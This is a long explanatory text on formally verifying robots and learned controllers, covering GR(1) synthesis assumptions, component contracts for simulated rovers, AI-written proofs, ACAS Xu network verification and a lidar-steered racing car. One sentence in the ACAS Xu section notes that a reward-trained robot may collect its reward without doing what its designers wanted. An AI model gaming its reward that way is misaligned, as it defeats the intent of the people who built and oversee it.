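The Nemo controller has no instruction for seeing Nemo in region 9, because the specification excludes this case. If the sensor reports him there anyway, whether correctly or because it has mistaken an orange cushion for him, the automaton has no valid next step and the robot will most likely stop with an error. The same can happen if someone picks the robot up and puts it down in another region.

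Bloem and colleagues warn that a system generated by GR(1) synthesis can behave arbitrarily once the environment has violated an assumption. The system isn't even guaranteed to stop, which would be a fairly harmless response for a robot on wheels.

In this case the assumption was unnecessary. If we delete it, Nemo can appear anywhere, and the robot can still stop and film him. Either he keeps appearing, which satisfies all four search goals, or he eventually stays away and the robot tours the four regions as before. The specification remains realizable, although there are now 24 possible states instead of 16. Engineers can therefore benefit from testing whether each assumption is needed, because removing one eliminates the risk that it will be violated.

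Many assumptions can't be deleted, and those about people are especially doubtful. In their article on human-robot interaction, Kress-Gazit and colleagues point out that all robots of one type can share a model, but there is no model of a typical human. One response is to repair the specification after an assumption is violated. *INPROVF* (2025), which uses language models for the repair, records a violation as what the sensors reported, what the robot was doing, and what the sensors reported next. For Nemo these would be "no Nemo", "in region 9, camera off" and "Nemo". *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) describes a method that weakens the assumptions until they fit what happened, then searches for guarantees that a controller can still meet, which may be weaker than the original ones.

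No finite observation can refute a recurring assumption such as □◇open, since a door that has been closed for a week might open tomorrow. If one door never opens again, the original formula no longer requires the robot to visit any room, even those it could easily reach. The robot must still obey its step-by-step rules for as long as the environment obeys its own.

Krishna and colleagues deal with this by preparing a separate strategy for every combination of assumptions that might hold. Ten doors would need 1,024 strategies. While the robot runs, a monitor for each door measures how long the door takes to reopen and estimates how likely it is to keep opening. The robot then picks among the strategies at random, favouring those that fit the estimates. Krishna and colleagues prove that the robot eventually settles on the best strategy for the doors that do keep opening, which took at most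 a few hundred steps in their benchmarks.

The proof also assumes that there is a limit on how long a working door stays closed, and that the robot's actions don't affect which doors keep opening, as long as it doesn't block them. A resident who shuts the bedroom door whenever she hears the vacuum cleaner coming would violate the second condition.

### What synthesis leaves to the engineer

Synthesis generates the controller's code directly from the requirements, which avoids the mistakes programmers make when writing it by hand, but not mistakes in the requirements themselves. The synthesis software must also be correct, but engineers can reuse it for many robots.

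Suppose a fire brigade reuses the Nemo specification to search a building, with "Nemo" now meaning any trapped person. The robot finds someone in region 5 and stays there with its camera on. Because seeing a person counts towards all four search goals, it never has to look in regions 1, 3 and 8, and it may never find a second person. The proof that the controller meets its specification is still valid, but the specification, which was adequate for finding one fish, is dangerous when several people may be trapped.

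Bloem and colleagues found that mistakes in a specification usually showed up at once, because either the specification became unrealizable or the generated system behaved nonsensically. Finding the cause was much harder. A mistake like the fire brigade's might also stay hidden until there were two people to rescue.

Other people may catch some of these mistakes by reading the specification. Kress-Gazit and colleagues admit that writing temporal logic takes experience and isn't always intuitive, but reading it seems to be easier. Bloem and colleagues showed a draft of their arbiter specification to the helpdesk at ARM, which publishes the standard for the connection, and the staff quickly found several errors.

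## A planetary rover verified part by part

The Care-O-bot proofs assumed that the robot's navigation worked, and the Nemo controller relied on separate motion controllers. Compositional verification handles such dependencies by proving properties of each component separately and then checking that the results fit together. Each component has a contract that states what it assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees if those assumptions hold. These contracts describe one part and its neighbours, whereas the assumptions and guarantees used in synthesis described the environment and the whole robot.

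Staff on Earth make most decisions for NASA's Curiosity rover, and a message takes 4 to 24 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars. In *Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover*, Cardoso, Farrell and colleagues (2020) gave a simulated Curiosity an agent, a program that makes the high-level decisions on board. The simulated rover patrols three waypoints, A, B and C. It should skip a waypoint while radiation there is high, and opening its arm or mast in strong wind is unsafe.

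### Four parts, four tools

The rover's software uses ROS (Robot Operating System), a framework in which separate programs called nodes exchange messages. The team chose a different tool for each critical part:

| Part | Tool | Examples of what it checked | What the result depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | AJPF, a model checker for agent programs | If the rover sets off for a waypoint, it eventually believes it is there | Reports of arrival are true |
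| Interface between agent and sensors | Dafny, a programming language with an automatic prover | The agent chooses no action until wheels, arm and mast are ready; the rover is never at B when radiation there is too high | Sensor readings are correct |
| Links to wheels, arm and mast | FDR4, a model checker for message passing | Every command starts on the right device and eventually gets a result | The model matches the ROS code |
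| Assumptions about the surroundings | ROSMonitoring, which generates runtime monitors | Wind and radiation readings are positive | It covers only the current run |

Like the Care-O-bot's kitchen property, the agent's property concerns only what the robot believes about its location. A formula proved with Dafny is also weak. It requires the rover to classify conditions as "fine" when wind and radiation are both below 5, but on its own it would also allow the rover to classify a storm as fine.

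The four sets of results about the rover remain separate until someone links them, a task Cardoso and colleagues left for future work.

### From the camera to the wheels

The same group had already outlined a way to make the link. Farrell, Cardoso and colleagues (2019), in *Modular Verification of Autonomous Space Robotics*, wrote assumptions and guarantees for a rover with four components in a chain. Cardoso, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Compositional Verification for Modular Robotic Systems*, then stated a rule for joining two contracts. Suppose component 1 sends its output to component 2, and write A for an assumption and G for a guarantee. If these three statements hold at every moment:

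A₁ → ◇G₁

A₂ → ◇G₂

G₁ → A₂

then so does this one:

A₁ → ◇G₂

If A₁ is true, the first component eventually makes G₁ true. At that moment A₂ is also true, so the second component eventually makes G₂ true. For a longer chain, we repeat the argument at each link.

Here is a simplified chain for a rover on a grid, with a plausible contract for the wheels. It applies to terrain that always has a rock-free route to the goal.

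| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Vision | The camera works | Its list contains exactly the squares with rocks |
| Planner | The list contains exactly the squares with rocks | It returns at least one plan, and every plan reaches the goal through neighbouring squares without rocks |
| Agent | There is at least one plan, and every plan reaches the goal without crossing a rock | It chooses one of the plans, and no other plan is shorter |
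| Wheels | The chosen plan reaches the goal through neighbouring squares without rocks | The rover reaches the goal without touching a rock |

For example, a rover on a three-by-three grid might start at (1,1), with its goal at (3,1) and a rock between them at (2,1). The vision system lists (2,1) as an obstacle. The planner finds four routes round the rock that don't revisit a square, one with four moves and three with six. The agent chooses the four-move route, and the wheels follow it.

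To prove that this works for every layout of rocks, we check that each component's guarantee implies the next one's assumption. Vision guarantees exactly what the planner assumes, and the planner's guarantee implies the agent's assumption. The link from the agent to the wheels fails, because the agent guarantees only that its plan is the shortest available, which doesn't imply that the plan avoids rocks. We have to add "and this plan reaches the goal through neighbouring squares without rocks" to the agent's guarantee, and "through neighbouring squares" to the agent's assumption. The agent can then meet its contract by passing on a plan unchanged. With these additions, we can use the rule to prove that if the camera works, the rover eventually reaches its goal without touching a rock.

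### Adding states instead of multiplying them

If each of the four components has 1,000 states, the whole rover can have up to 10^12 states, but checking the components separately means searching only 4,000. Adding a fifth component of the same size raises the rover's maximum to 10^15 states and the separate search to 5,000.

Verifying the rover part by part requires someone to find suitable assumptions. The planner must work for every list of rocks that its assumption allows, including layouts that never occur on Mars, so it may fail a check even though the complete rover would be safe. Narrowing the assumption makes the planner easier to verify, but the vision system must then guarantee more.

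Verifying a robot part by part also lets engineers switch methods when one can't handle a particular part. *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025) describes another inspection rover, for which researchers formalised 28 requirements. *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2022) reports that a model checker couldn't verify that rover's planner on grids larger than 4 × 4. Theorem proving covered grids of any size, but only for a more abstract version of the planner.

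Contracts also limit how much must be proved again when a component changes. Luckcuck and colleagues replaced one verified agent with another written in Dafny, and because both met the same contract, the proofs about the other components still applied. They judged that their method would fit 20 of 56 published verification efforts. Another 20 involved swarms or other distributed systems with an unspecified number of similar members, which their rules can't handle.

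### When the contract is about the world

The fullest application of these rules is to a wheeled Jackal robot that measures radiation at 12 waypoints in a simulated nuclear waste store. Luckcuck and colleagues gave each of its four components a contract:

| Component | Assumes | Guarantees | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Localisation | Nothing | It outputs a single estimated position | Code review |
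| Navigation | There is a single estimated position | It reports arrival exactly when the estimate matches the place the robot was sent to | 47 simulated trips |
| Radiation sensor | The reading isn't negative | It marks the waypoint as inspected and labels readings below 120 green, from 120 to below 250 orange, and higher ones red | Proof by hand |
| Agent | The label is green, orange or red | It inspects each new waypoint, continues if the label is green, and otherwise returns to the exit | Model checking with AJPF |

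On the simulated trips, the robot stopped an average of 21 centimetres from its goal. The researchers had set a tolerance of 25 centimetres and concluded that navigation met its contract. But the worst trip ended 43 centimetres away, and the composition rule requires the contract to hold on every trip, not just on average.

The localisation contract guarantees a single estimate of the robot's position but does not require it to be correct, so a component that always reported the robot to be at the exit would satisfy the contract.

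A stronger contract, like the one for vision in the chain above, is easy to write but nobody can prove it from the software alone, because whether a square contains a rock is a fact about Mars. Cardoso and colleagues therefore left their obstacle detector to testing, since it might contain a learned component. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* calls for new specification languages for perception, which could describe a component that is right with a certain probability on data similar to its training data. (For an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera, a later case, researchers derived a contract for the camera network.)

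### Circles and gaps

The composition rule also fails if contracts depend on each other in a circle. Suppose localisation guarantees a correct position estimate if the rover drives smoothly, and the driving software guarantees smooth driving if the position estimate is correct. Both contracts can be true while the rover drives jerkily and its position estimate is wrong. One remedy is induction over time. Both guarantees hold throughout if they hold at the start and each one depends only on the other at the previous step.

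Luckcuck and colleagues exclude circular contracts, although data in their robot flows in a circle. The agent sends commands to navigation, which reports arrivals back to the agent. This loop doesn't make the contracts circular, because navigation's assumption concerns only the position estimate and so doesn't depend on anything the agent guarantees.

Other problems come from things that no contract covers. The Curiosity and Jackal studies both assume that the battery lasts, but every drive, arm movement and computation draws on the same battery. A rover could satisfy all its contracts and still run out of power far from a charger. For the rover with 28 requirements, an earlier project had stated "never runs out of battery" as a goal for the whole system and proved it from the component contracts. When Luckcuck and colleagues started from the contracts without stating that goal, they could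 derive only that the rover recharges fully when it needs to.

Timing is also a gap, because ◇ sets no deadline. An agent might decide to open the mast after reading a low wind speed, but open it ten minutes later in a gale. The rule for components with several inputs assumes that each output stays valid until the others arrive, and engineers have to check this themselves.

### Five contracts at 99%

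Contracts that involve sensors and motors may hold only most of the time. If five contracts each hold 99% of the time and their failures are independent, all five hold at once 0.99⁵ ≈ 95.1% of the time.

Independence is doubtful because one dust storm can obscure the camera, clog the wind sensor and weaken the solar panels. This doesn't make the average worse. If five failures each occur 1% of the time, together they take up at most 5% of the time, so the joint figure can't fall below 95%. It would rise to 99% if all the failures coincided.

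The average can hide a serious problem, though. Suppose storms occupy 2% of the time, and each contract holds 60% of the time during a storm and 99.8% of the time otherwise, which is still 99% overall. If the failures are independent within each kind of weather, all five contracts hold together about 97% of the time on average, but only 8% of the time in a storm. An engineer who tested the components separately and multiplied their overall success rates would miss this drop during storms.

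### One guarantee in three versions

Even if every check succeeds, the results may concern different properties. Luckcuck and colleagues acknowledge that their contracts have no formal link to the tools that check them. Such a link could have exposed a mistake in the Jackal agent's contract.

Two of the agent's guarantees conflict at waypoint 12, the last one. The first requires the agent to command an inspection at any waypoint it hasn't inspected, and the second requires it to command a move to the exit when there are no more waypoints. Both conditions are true when the robot arrives, but the agent can issue only one command at a time, so no program can satisfy the contract there.

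The actual program inspects waypoint 12 and then leaves. It passed model checking because the researchers translated the guarantees separately, each with its own "eventually", so one command could follow the other. Their software also generated a runtime monitor from the contract, but the monitor's version of the exit rule omits the case where no waypoints remain. The same guarantee therefore differs between the contract, the model checker's property and the monitor.

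*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* treats combining results from different techniques as an open problem, including whether techniques applied to different parts verify the same property and whether overall confidence can be quantified. Farrell and colleagues had proposed a measure of that confidence in 2019. They considered three kinds of evidence (testing, testing in simulation and formal methods) for each of four components, and counted 9 of the 12 possible combinations, or 75%. This score weights every combination equally, so removing the only kind of evidence for vision would lower it just to 67%, even though the rover would then be driving on the output of an unchecked camera system.

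Automation can at least reduce the work of translating requirements by hand. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) describes templates that turn requirements into formal statements, which two model checkers or a theorem prover then check. The results go into one assurance case, a structured argument that the system is acceptable. If a check fails, an engineer still has to examine the counterexample separately.

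### Who writes the proofs

Proofs about software have traditionally taken a lot of expert labour. The standard example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that verifying seL4's 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or about 23 lines of proof per line of code.

Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that language models are well suited to this work because a proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model can try again. Progress in 2026 was fast. In April, *PROMISE* (2026) still described AI-written proofs as far from scaling to large projects. In July, Kan and Kan (2026) reported in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* that Claude Opus 4.7 had proved, without expert help, every lemma they gave it, including all 318 in a collection where earlier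 AI provers had managed barely one in eight.

In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced proofs about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Claude wrote the proofs in a project with the company Theorem, and they run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026). They establish that test programs built from these libraries finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs apply to inputs under 64 megabytes on a modelled processor and operating system.

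In 2020, Cardoso and colleagues used runtime monitors for Curiosity partly because they considered it infeasible to verify C++ or Python code directly. Anthropic's project makes that reason much weaker, at least for compiled code. But its test programs each run as a single thread, whereas a robot's nodes run side by side and exchange messages.

There is less evidence about AI-written proofs for robot software. *Can LLMs Prove Robotic Path Planning Optimality?* (March 2026) tested models on 34 proofs from robotics papers, each establishing how far a planner's solution can fall short of the best possible one. The models struggled when given only the problem and the algorithm, and did better when the researchers also supplied useful lemmas. Given the results from July and October, newer models would probably do better.

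AI could take over the rover's hand proof about the radiation sensor and write the invariants that Dafny needs. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) describes a tool that already uses language models to add such annotations. Writing models and contracts will probably remain laborious for longer. The 123 libraries came with tests that try to crash them with unusual inputs, and "never crashes" is a useful specification for almost any library. It is not enough for a rover's planner, which can run without crashing and still send the rover into a crater. Somebody has to describe the terrain, the wind and the battery, and decide whether stopping 21 centimetres from a waypoint counts as arriving.

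Making proofs easier to produce would expose some bad contracts. An AI prover that tried to verify the Jackal agent against its contract as written would get stuck at waypoint 12, and an engineer could find the contradiction there. If the contradiction were in an assumption, the proof would succeed immediately, because any guarantee follows from an assumption that can never be true.

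## A collision-avoidance network for aircraft

Engineers can read the code of a rover's planner, but they learn very little from reading a neural network, because its behaviour comes from thousands of numbers adjusted during training, few of which mean anything on their own. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, became the standard test of whether anyone can prove anything about such a network.

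When another aircraft (the intruder) comes near, ACAS Xu issues one of five advisories: a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second, or "clear of conflict", which means that no turn is necessary. Its developers computed the best advisories in advance and stored them in a lookup table. The table took up more than 2 gigabytes, a worrying amount for certified aircraft computers, so they trained 45 neural networks to approximate it, which together fit into 3 megabytes. There is one network for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude. Each network takes five numbers (the distance to the intruder, the direction to it, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft) and gives every advisory a score, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

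Developers had tested earlier versions of the ACAS Xu system on 1.5 million simulated encounters, which left infinitely many untested. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) set out to verify certain properties for all possible encounters. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons in six layers, while the specialised tools of the time could handle only 10 to 20 neurons.

### Neurons that are on or off

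A neuron in these networks multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up, and applies a function called ReLU, for rectified linear unit:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

If the sum is positive, the neuron is on and passes the sum along unchanged; otherwise it is off and outputs 0. Once we know which neurons are on, the network reduces to linear equations, which computers solve quickly. But 300 neurons have 2^300 on-off patterns, a number with 91 digits, so state explosion occurs here too, with neurons in place of variables.

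A network with two neurons is small enough to verify by hand. Its input x lies between −1 and 1, and it computes

a = ReLU(x), b = ReLU(−x), y = a + b

Suppose the specification requires y to stay below 1.5. A tool looks for a counterexample, an allowed x for which y is at least 1.5.

Reluplex, the tool that Katz and colleagues built, extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear inequalities. It treats a neuron's input and output as separate variables and lets them disagree for a while. In our example everything starts at 0. Since y has to be at least 1.5, the tool raises y and the output of neuron a to 1.5. Now the neuron's output doesn't match its input, which is still 0, so the tool raises the input to 1.5 as well. That pushes x to 1.5, which is out of range. Further repairs each break something else. After five repairs to the same neuron, Reluplex splits the problem into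 two cases:

- If a is on, x is at least 0. Then −x is at most 0, so b is off, and y = x, which is at most 1.
- If a is off, x is at most 0. Then y = b = −x, which is again at most 1.

Neither case allows y to reach 1.5, so the property holds. One split covered all four on-off patterns because settling a also settled b. This also happens in larger networks. On ACAS Xu, Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10% of the neurons often settled all the others.

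### Why some networks will always be hard

Splitting can be slow. Katz and colleagues proved that verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete, so every known algorithm for it can take exponential time in the worst case.

Their proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle, 3-SAT, asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "p or q or r". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, one neuron can evaluate this clause:

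1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − r)

The result is 1 if at least one of the three is true, and 0 if none is. A network can evaluate every clause this way and add up the results. With 50 clauses, the output reaches 50 only if all of them are true. A few extra neurons keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. A tool that could quickly tell whether any network's output can reach a given number could therefore solve any 3-SAT puzzle quickly, and researchers have looked for a fast way to do that for decades.

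This is still better than the situation for hybrid automata, where no program can always give an answer. Splitting on every neuron in a ReLU network will eventually give one, though it could take longer than a human lifetime.

### Bounds before branches

The fastest current tools try to avoid splitting by first over-approximating the network's output. Reachability analysis does the same, but these tools work through the network's layers instead of through time.

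In the two-neuron network, a and b each lie between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. That is correct but too loose to prove that y stays below 1.5. The calculation ignores the fact that a and b depend on the same x and can't both be 1. Straight-line bounds preserve this connection. For any z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2. Applying this to both neurons gives

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1

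The x cancels out, and the proof is finished without a single split.

Straight-line bounds can also be too loose. Suppose the network outputs a − b − x instead, which is always exactly 0. The best straight-line bounds prove only that this output is at most 0.5. If the specification requires it to stay below 0.25, the tool has to split on a neuron, after which the bounds on each half are exactly 0. In a method called branch and bound, tools keep computing bounds and splitting where they are too loose until they have proved every branch or found a counterexample. Graphics processors speed this up by handling many branches at once. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best tools in this year's contest all combine linear bounds with branch and bound.

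### From fifty hours to eight seconds

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for the ACAS Xu networks. The competition still uses all ten and applies the first four to every network, for a total of 186 checks. Three tools completed all 186 within the limit of 116 seconds each. One of them, Vibecheck, came second overall. Two researchers at Stony Brook University had an AI system, Claude Code, write it over two months.

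| Property | Reluplex, 2017 | Vibecheck, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | Proved for 41 networks, about 2.7 hours each; no answer for 4 | Proved for all 45, 3 to 5 seconds each |
| 3. If the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the advisory is not "clear of conflict" | Proved for 42 networks, about 11 minutes each | Proved for the same 42, 2 to 6 seconds each |
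| 6. If the intruder is far away, the advisory is "clear of conflict" | Proved in 50 hours | Proved in 8.4 seconds |
| 7. If the vertical separation is large, the advisory is never a strong turn | No answer | Counterexample in 1.5 seconds |
| 8. If the vertical separation is large and the last advisory was "weak left", the next is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | Counterexample in 11 hours | Counterexample in 1.3 seconds |

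Checking property 6 now takes less than a twenty-thousandth of the time Reluplex needed. Some of the speedup comes from the graphics processors the competition provides, and some from the fact that Reluplex was only a proof of concept, but much of it comes from better bounds. Property 7, which Reluplex could not settle, turned out to be false.

The 186 checks produced 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples, but not every counterexample is a fault in the network. Six come from applying properties 3 and 4 to three networks that Katz and colleagues had deliberately left out. Another 39 concern property 2, under which "clear of conflict" should never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and slow. Reluplex had already found violations of this property in 35 networks. Katz and colleagues accepted these, in effect treating the specification as too strict, because the networks strongly favour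 repeating their previous advisory. That preference doesn't explain five of the 39 newer counterexamples, which come from networks for which the previous advisory was itself "clear of conflict", so a preference for repeating it should have improved its score.

The violation of property 8 was a real error, since the network disagreed with the lookup table. Katz and colleagues planned to fix it by retraining the network, which would mean repeating the earlier proofs about it. (The case of the motorway car deals with learning after a proof.)

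### What the tools could solve in 2026

Neural network verification has grown quickly as a field. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, counted eight teams and 16 sets of problems in the main track. A year later there were eleven teams and 24 sets, with 3,373 problems in all. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Its results varied widely from set to set:

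| Problem set | Largest network (weights) | What the tool has to prove | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The advisory is right in a given range of situations | 186 of 186 |
| Quadrotor control | 275 | The controller brings a simulated quadrotor back to a steady state | 80 of 80 |
| Indoor robot camera | 7.4 million | A tiny camera movement doesn't change what the network recognises | 99 of 100 |
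| Large image classifier | 138 million | Small changes to some or all pixels don't change the label | 18 of 18 |
| Traffic signs | 1.7 million | Small changes to the image don't change the sign | 36 of 45, all counterexamples |
| Vision transformers | 76,000 | Small changes to the image don't change the label | 123 of 200 |

Size alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The image classifier has about 1,800 times as many weights as the larger transformer, but some of its verification problems allow only a single pixel to change. Transformers also contain operations that are harder to enclose between straight lines than ReLU. The transformers that now control robots are thousands of times larger than those in the competition, which have only two or three layers.

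The property matters as much as the solve rate. In the indoor robot set, "tiny" means a camera movement of, for example, a hundredth of a millimetre. A robot's camera shakes by far more than that whenever the robot moves, so 99 solved problems out of 100 say little about whether it will recognise a chair on its way through a room. (The taxiway case looks at networks that steer by images.)

The overall figure of 94% also depends on the choice of problems. Participants vote on which sets to include, and several proposers removed problems that a basic method could already solve, so the figure isn't an estimate for networks in general. No one checks the proofs independently, and the competition accepts a claim that a property holds unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties, 77 more than α,β-CROWN, and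 received full marks. Its method may be better, but the competition penalised ten of its answers on other problems, and the designers of the transformer set had already removed most cases with known counterexamples, which makes a false proof hard to expose. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

### Right answers that come too late

Each of the ten ACAS Xu properties concerns a single output of the network, but an encounter between aircraft involves dozens in a row. A single output can come too late to prevent a collision, as in Property 3, which covers an intruder between 1,500 and 1,800 feet straight ahead, with each aircraft flying towards the other at 960 feet per second or more. They will meet in less than a second. Even if the aircraft starts a strong turn immediately, it moves only about 22 feet to the side in that time. If both are at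 the same altitude, they will pass within 500 feet of each other, which counts as a near mid-air collision, whatever the network advises. The property has been proved and is worth having, but only earlier advisories could have kept the aircraft far enough apart.

A proof that covers whole encounters has to include the closed loop formed by the networks and the motion of both aircraft. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, attempted such a proof under favorable assumptions, with perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows every advisory immediately, and an intruder that flies straight at a constant speed. A system that is unsafe under these conditions will also be unsafe under worse ones.

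Their method rounds positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the network. A bounded region then contains finitely many different inputs, so a computer can run the network on each one without analysing any neurons. This works for a network of any size or design, provided it has few input variables, and the racing car's laser scanner has too many. The search starts from all possible near collisions, which the researchers divided into 1,267,200 sets, and goes backwards one second at a time. At each step it keeps only the earlier situations in which the networks would have issued the advisory that leads to the near collision. If it reaches a moment when the aircraft were still outside the system's range of about 18 kilometres, it has found a complete encounter that ends in a near collision.

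It usually found one within a minute. Bak and Tran replayed the encounters on the original networks, without rounding, and the aircraft still came too close. In one case, a slow aircraft began to turn as soon as a fast intruder came into range, but couldn't get out of the way in time. A longer range might fix that. Another case is more disturbing, because the aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's path when the system turned it back into danger. In a third, the advisory switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision. The intruder was then directly behind, where the angle giving its direction jumps from −180 to 180 degrees, and Bak and Tran suspect that this jump caused the switch.

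Random simulation would have missed many of these encounters. In batches of 1.5 million simulated flights, Bak and Tran found about 17 near collisions per batch when the aircraft stayed at the same altitude. When the aircraft started at different altitudes and were converging, the average was 0.07 per batch, or about seven in 150 million flights.

One proof of safety succeeded, for aircraft that fly at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. It took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases, checking for collisions once every second. The proof applies only to the version with rounding, since the original networks might behave differently between grid points. Engineers could build the rounding into the aircraft to get a system they can verify, but its advisories would be slightly worse. The unsafe encounters involved an early prototype, so they aren't evidence about later versions of ACAS Xu.

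### Rounding errors

Most verification algorithms reason about real numbers, which have unlimited precision, while the computer on an aircraft rounds every result. The two can give different answers. Consider a network with one neuron:

y = ReLU(x + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216

With real numbers, y equals x for every x between 0 and 1, so a tool could prove that y is at least 0.5 whenever x is between 0.6 and 1. But the usual 32-bit format cannot represent any number between 16,777,216 and 16,777,218. The computer rounds the sum down to 16,777,216, subtracts 16,777,216, and outputs 0. The program therefore violates the property for every input the proof covers, even though the proof is mathematically correct.

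Trained networks rarely contain such extreme numbers. Their rounding errors are usually tiny and matter only when two advisories have almost the same score or when someone is looking for an input that exploits them.

Verification tools round their own calculations too. Exact arithmetic would have made Reluplex at least ten times slower, so Katz and colleagues used floating-point numbers. They measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and rebuilt the equations if it exceeded one millionth. They acknowledged that these checks increase confidence in the results but don't guarantee them.

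One of the Reluplex results may be wrong. Of the 36 networks tested on property 2, Reluplex reported that one satisfied it and 35 violated it. Going by the order in which Ladner and colleagues list the networks, the 2026 tools proved the property for two of the same 36 and found counterexamples for the other 34. Rounding or a small change in how the competition states the property could explain the difference.

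The competition changed its rules in 2026 to deal with borderline cases. Earlier contests accepted counterexamples that violated a property only within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted it, and both results could be valid under the rules. Now a counterexample disproves another tool's result only if it violates the property with no tolerance when the organisers run the network on their reference software. This makes the scoring consistent, but an aircraft's processor might add the same numbers in a different order and get a slightly different result. PyRAT, a leading tool, allows for rounding errors in its bounds when it runs on an ordinary processor. Bak and Tran avoid the problem inside the network by running it instead of reasoning about it, but their result depends on the aircraft doing the arithmetic in the same way.

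### A table to imitate

ACAS Xu had an unusually clear specification for a learned component. The lookup table contained the intended advisory for a very large number of situations, so the researchers could identify regions where the advisory should be uniform and write properties for them. When the network violated property 8, a comparison with the table confirmed that the network was wrong.

Developers of most learned robots have no comparable table. Nobody has listed, for example, what a household robot carrying soup should do when a toddler and a dog run into the kitchen. Manganaris and colleagues note that developers usually specify behaviour through rewards or demonstrations instead. A robot may find a way to collect the reward without doing what its designers wanted, and demonstrations cover only the situations that somebody thought to include.

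A computer calculated the table of ACAS Xu advisories from a mathematical model of how aircraft tend to move, with penalties for collisions and unnecessary alerts. Errors in that model can cause errors in the table. Bak and Tran tested the networks but not the table, so their study does not show whether the turn back into the intruder's path was introduced by the compression or was already in the table. If it was already there, retraining the network to match the table more closely would preserve the mistake.

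## A racing car that steers by laser scanner

The ACAS Xu networks receive five numbers that describe an encounter. Most robots must work out their situation from raw sensor data, and a single scan can contain hundreds of numbers. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020), in *Case Study*, tried to verify a robot of this kind together with its sensor and motion. They then drove it down a real hallway to test whether the proofs predicted its behaviour.

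The robot is an F1/10, a one-tenth-scale car built for autonomous racing. The platform is now called RoboRacer, according to the survey *Advancing Autonomous Racing* (2025). The car can reach 40 miles per hour, but the researchers fixed the throttle to keep it at or below 2.4 metres per second. It drives clockwise round a square of hallways. Its only sensor is a lidar, a laser scanner that sends out 1,081 rays across 270 degrees and measures the distance to whatever each ray hits, up to 5 metres. Ten times a second, a neural network reads some of these distances and sets a steering angle of up to 15 degrees either way.

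The network learned to steer in simulation by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and training favours those that earn a reward. It gained 10 points for each step without a crash and lost 100 for a crash. It also lost points for steering sharply outside the turns, partly because smooth controllers are easier to verify.

The specification is that the car stays at least 0.3 metres from the walls for seven seconds, starting anywhere in a 20-centimetre-wide strip in the middle of the hallway. In that time, the car turns the first corner and drives about halfway down the next hallway.

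### From positions to scans to steering

A proof about the closed loop has to follow the car, the scanner and the network as they affect one another. For each tenth of a second, the analysis goes through four steps:

1. It starts with a set of possible states, each consisting of a position, a speed and a heading.
2. It computes the set of scans that the car could receive in those states, as a range of distances for each ray.
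3. It passes this set through the network to get the range of possible steering angles.
4. It moves every state forward by a tenth of a second under every one of those steering angles, which gives the next set of states.

The fourth step uses a standard simplified model of a car:

ẋ = v cos θ, ẏ = v sin θ, v̇ = 1.633 (2.4 − v), θ̇ = v tan δ / 0.45

Here x and y give the position in metres, v is the speed, θ is the heading and δ is the steering angle. A dot over a variable means its rate of change, and 0.45 metres is the distance between the axles. The model ignores sideways slipping, which is small at this speed.

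Each step over-approximates its result, as is usual in reachability analysis. The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) calls the resulting sequence of sets a reachable tube. If the tube does not touch the 0.3-metre margin within 70 rounds, the property holds.

### How small errors grow

The problem is that each round starts from the previous round's over-approximation. Suppose, to simplify, that the car could move straight sideways and each command took it halfway back to the centre line. A car 10 centimetres off centre would be 5 centimetres off after one command and 2.5 after two.

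If the car can start anywhere up to 10 centimetres to either side of the centre line, the network's commands range from 5 centimetres left to 5 centimetres right. An analysis that records only these two ranges must allow for a car that is 10 centimetres too far left and moves another 5 centimetres left, although the network would never command that. The possible offset grows to 15 centimetres after one step, then to 22.5, 33.8 and 50.6. The car has to stay within 45 centimetres of the centre line in a hallway 1.5 metres wide, so the proof fails at the fourth step.

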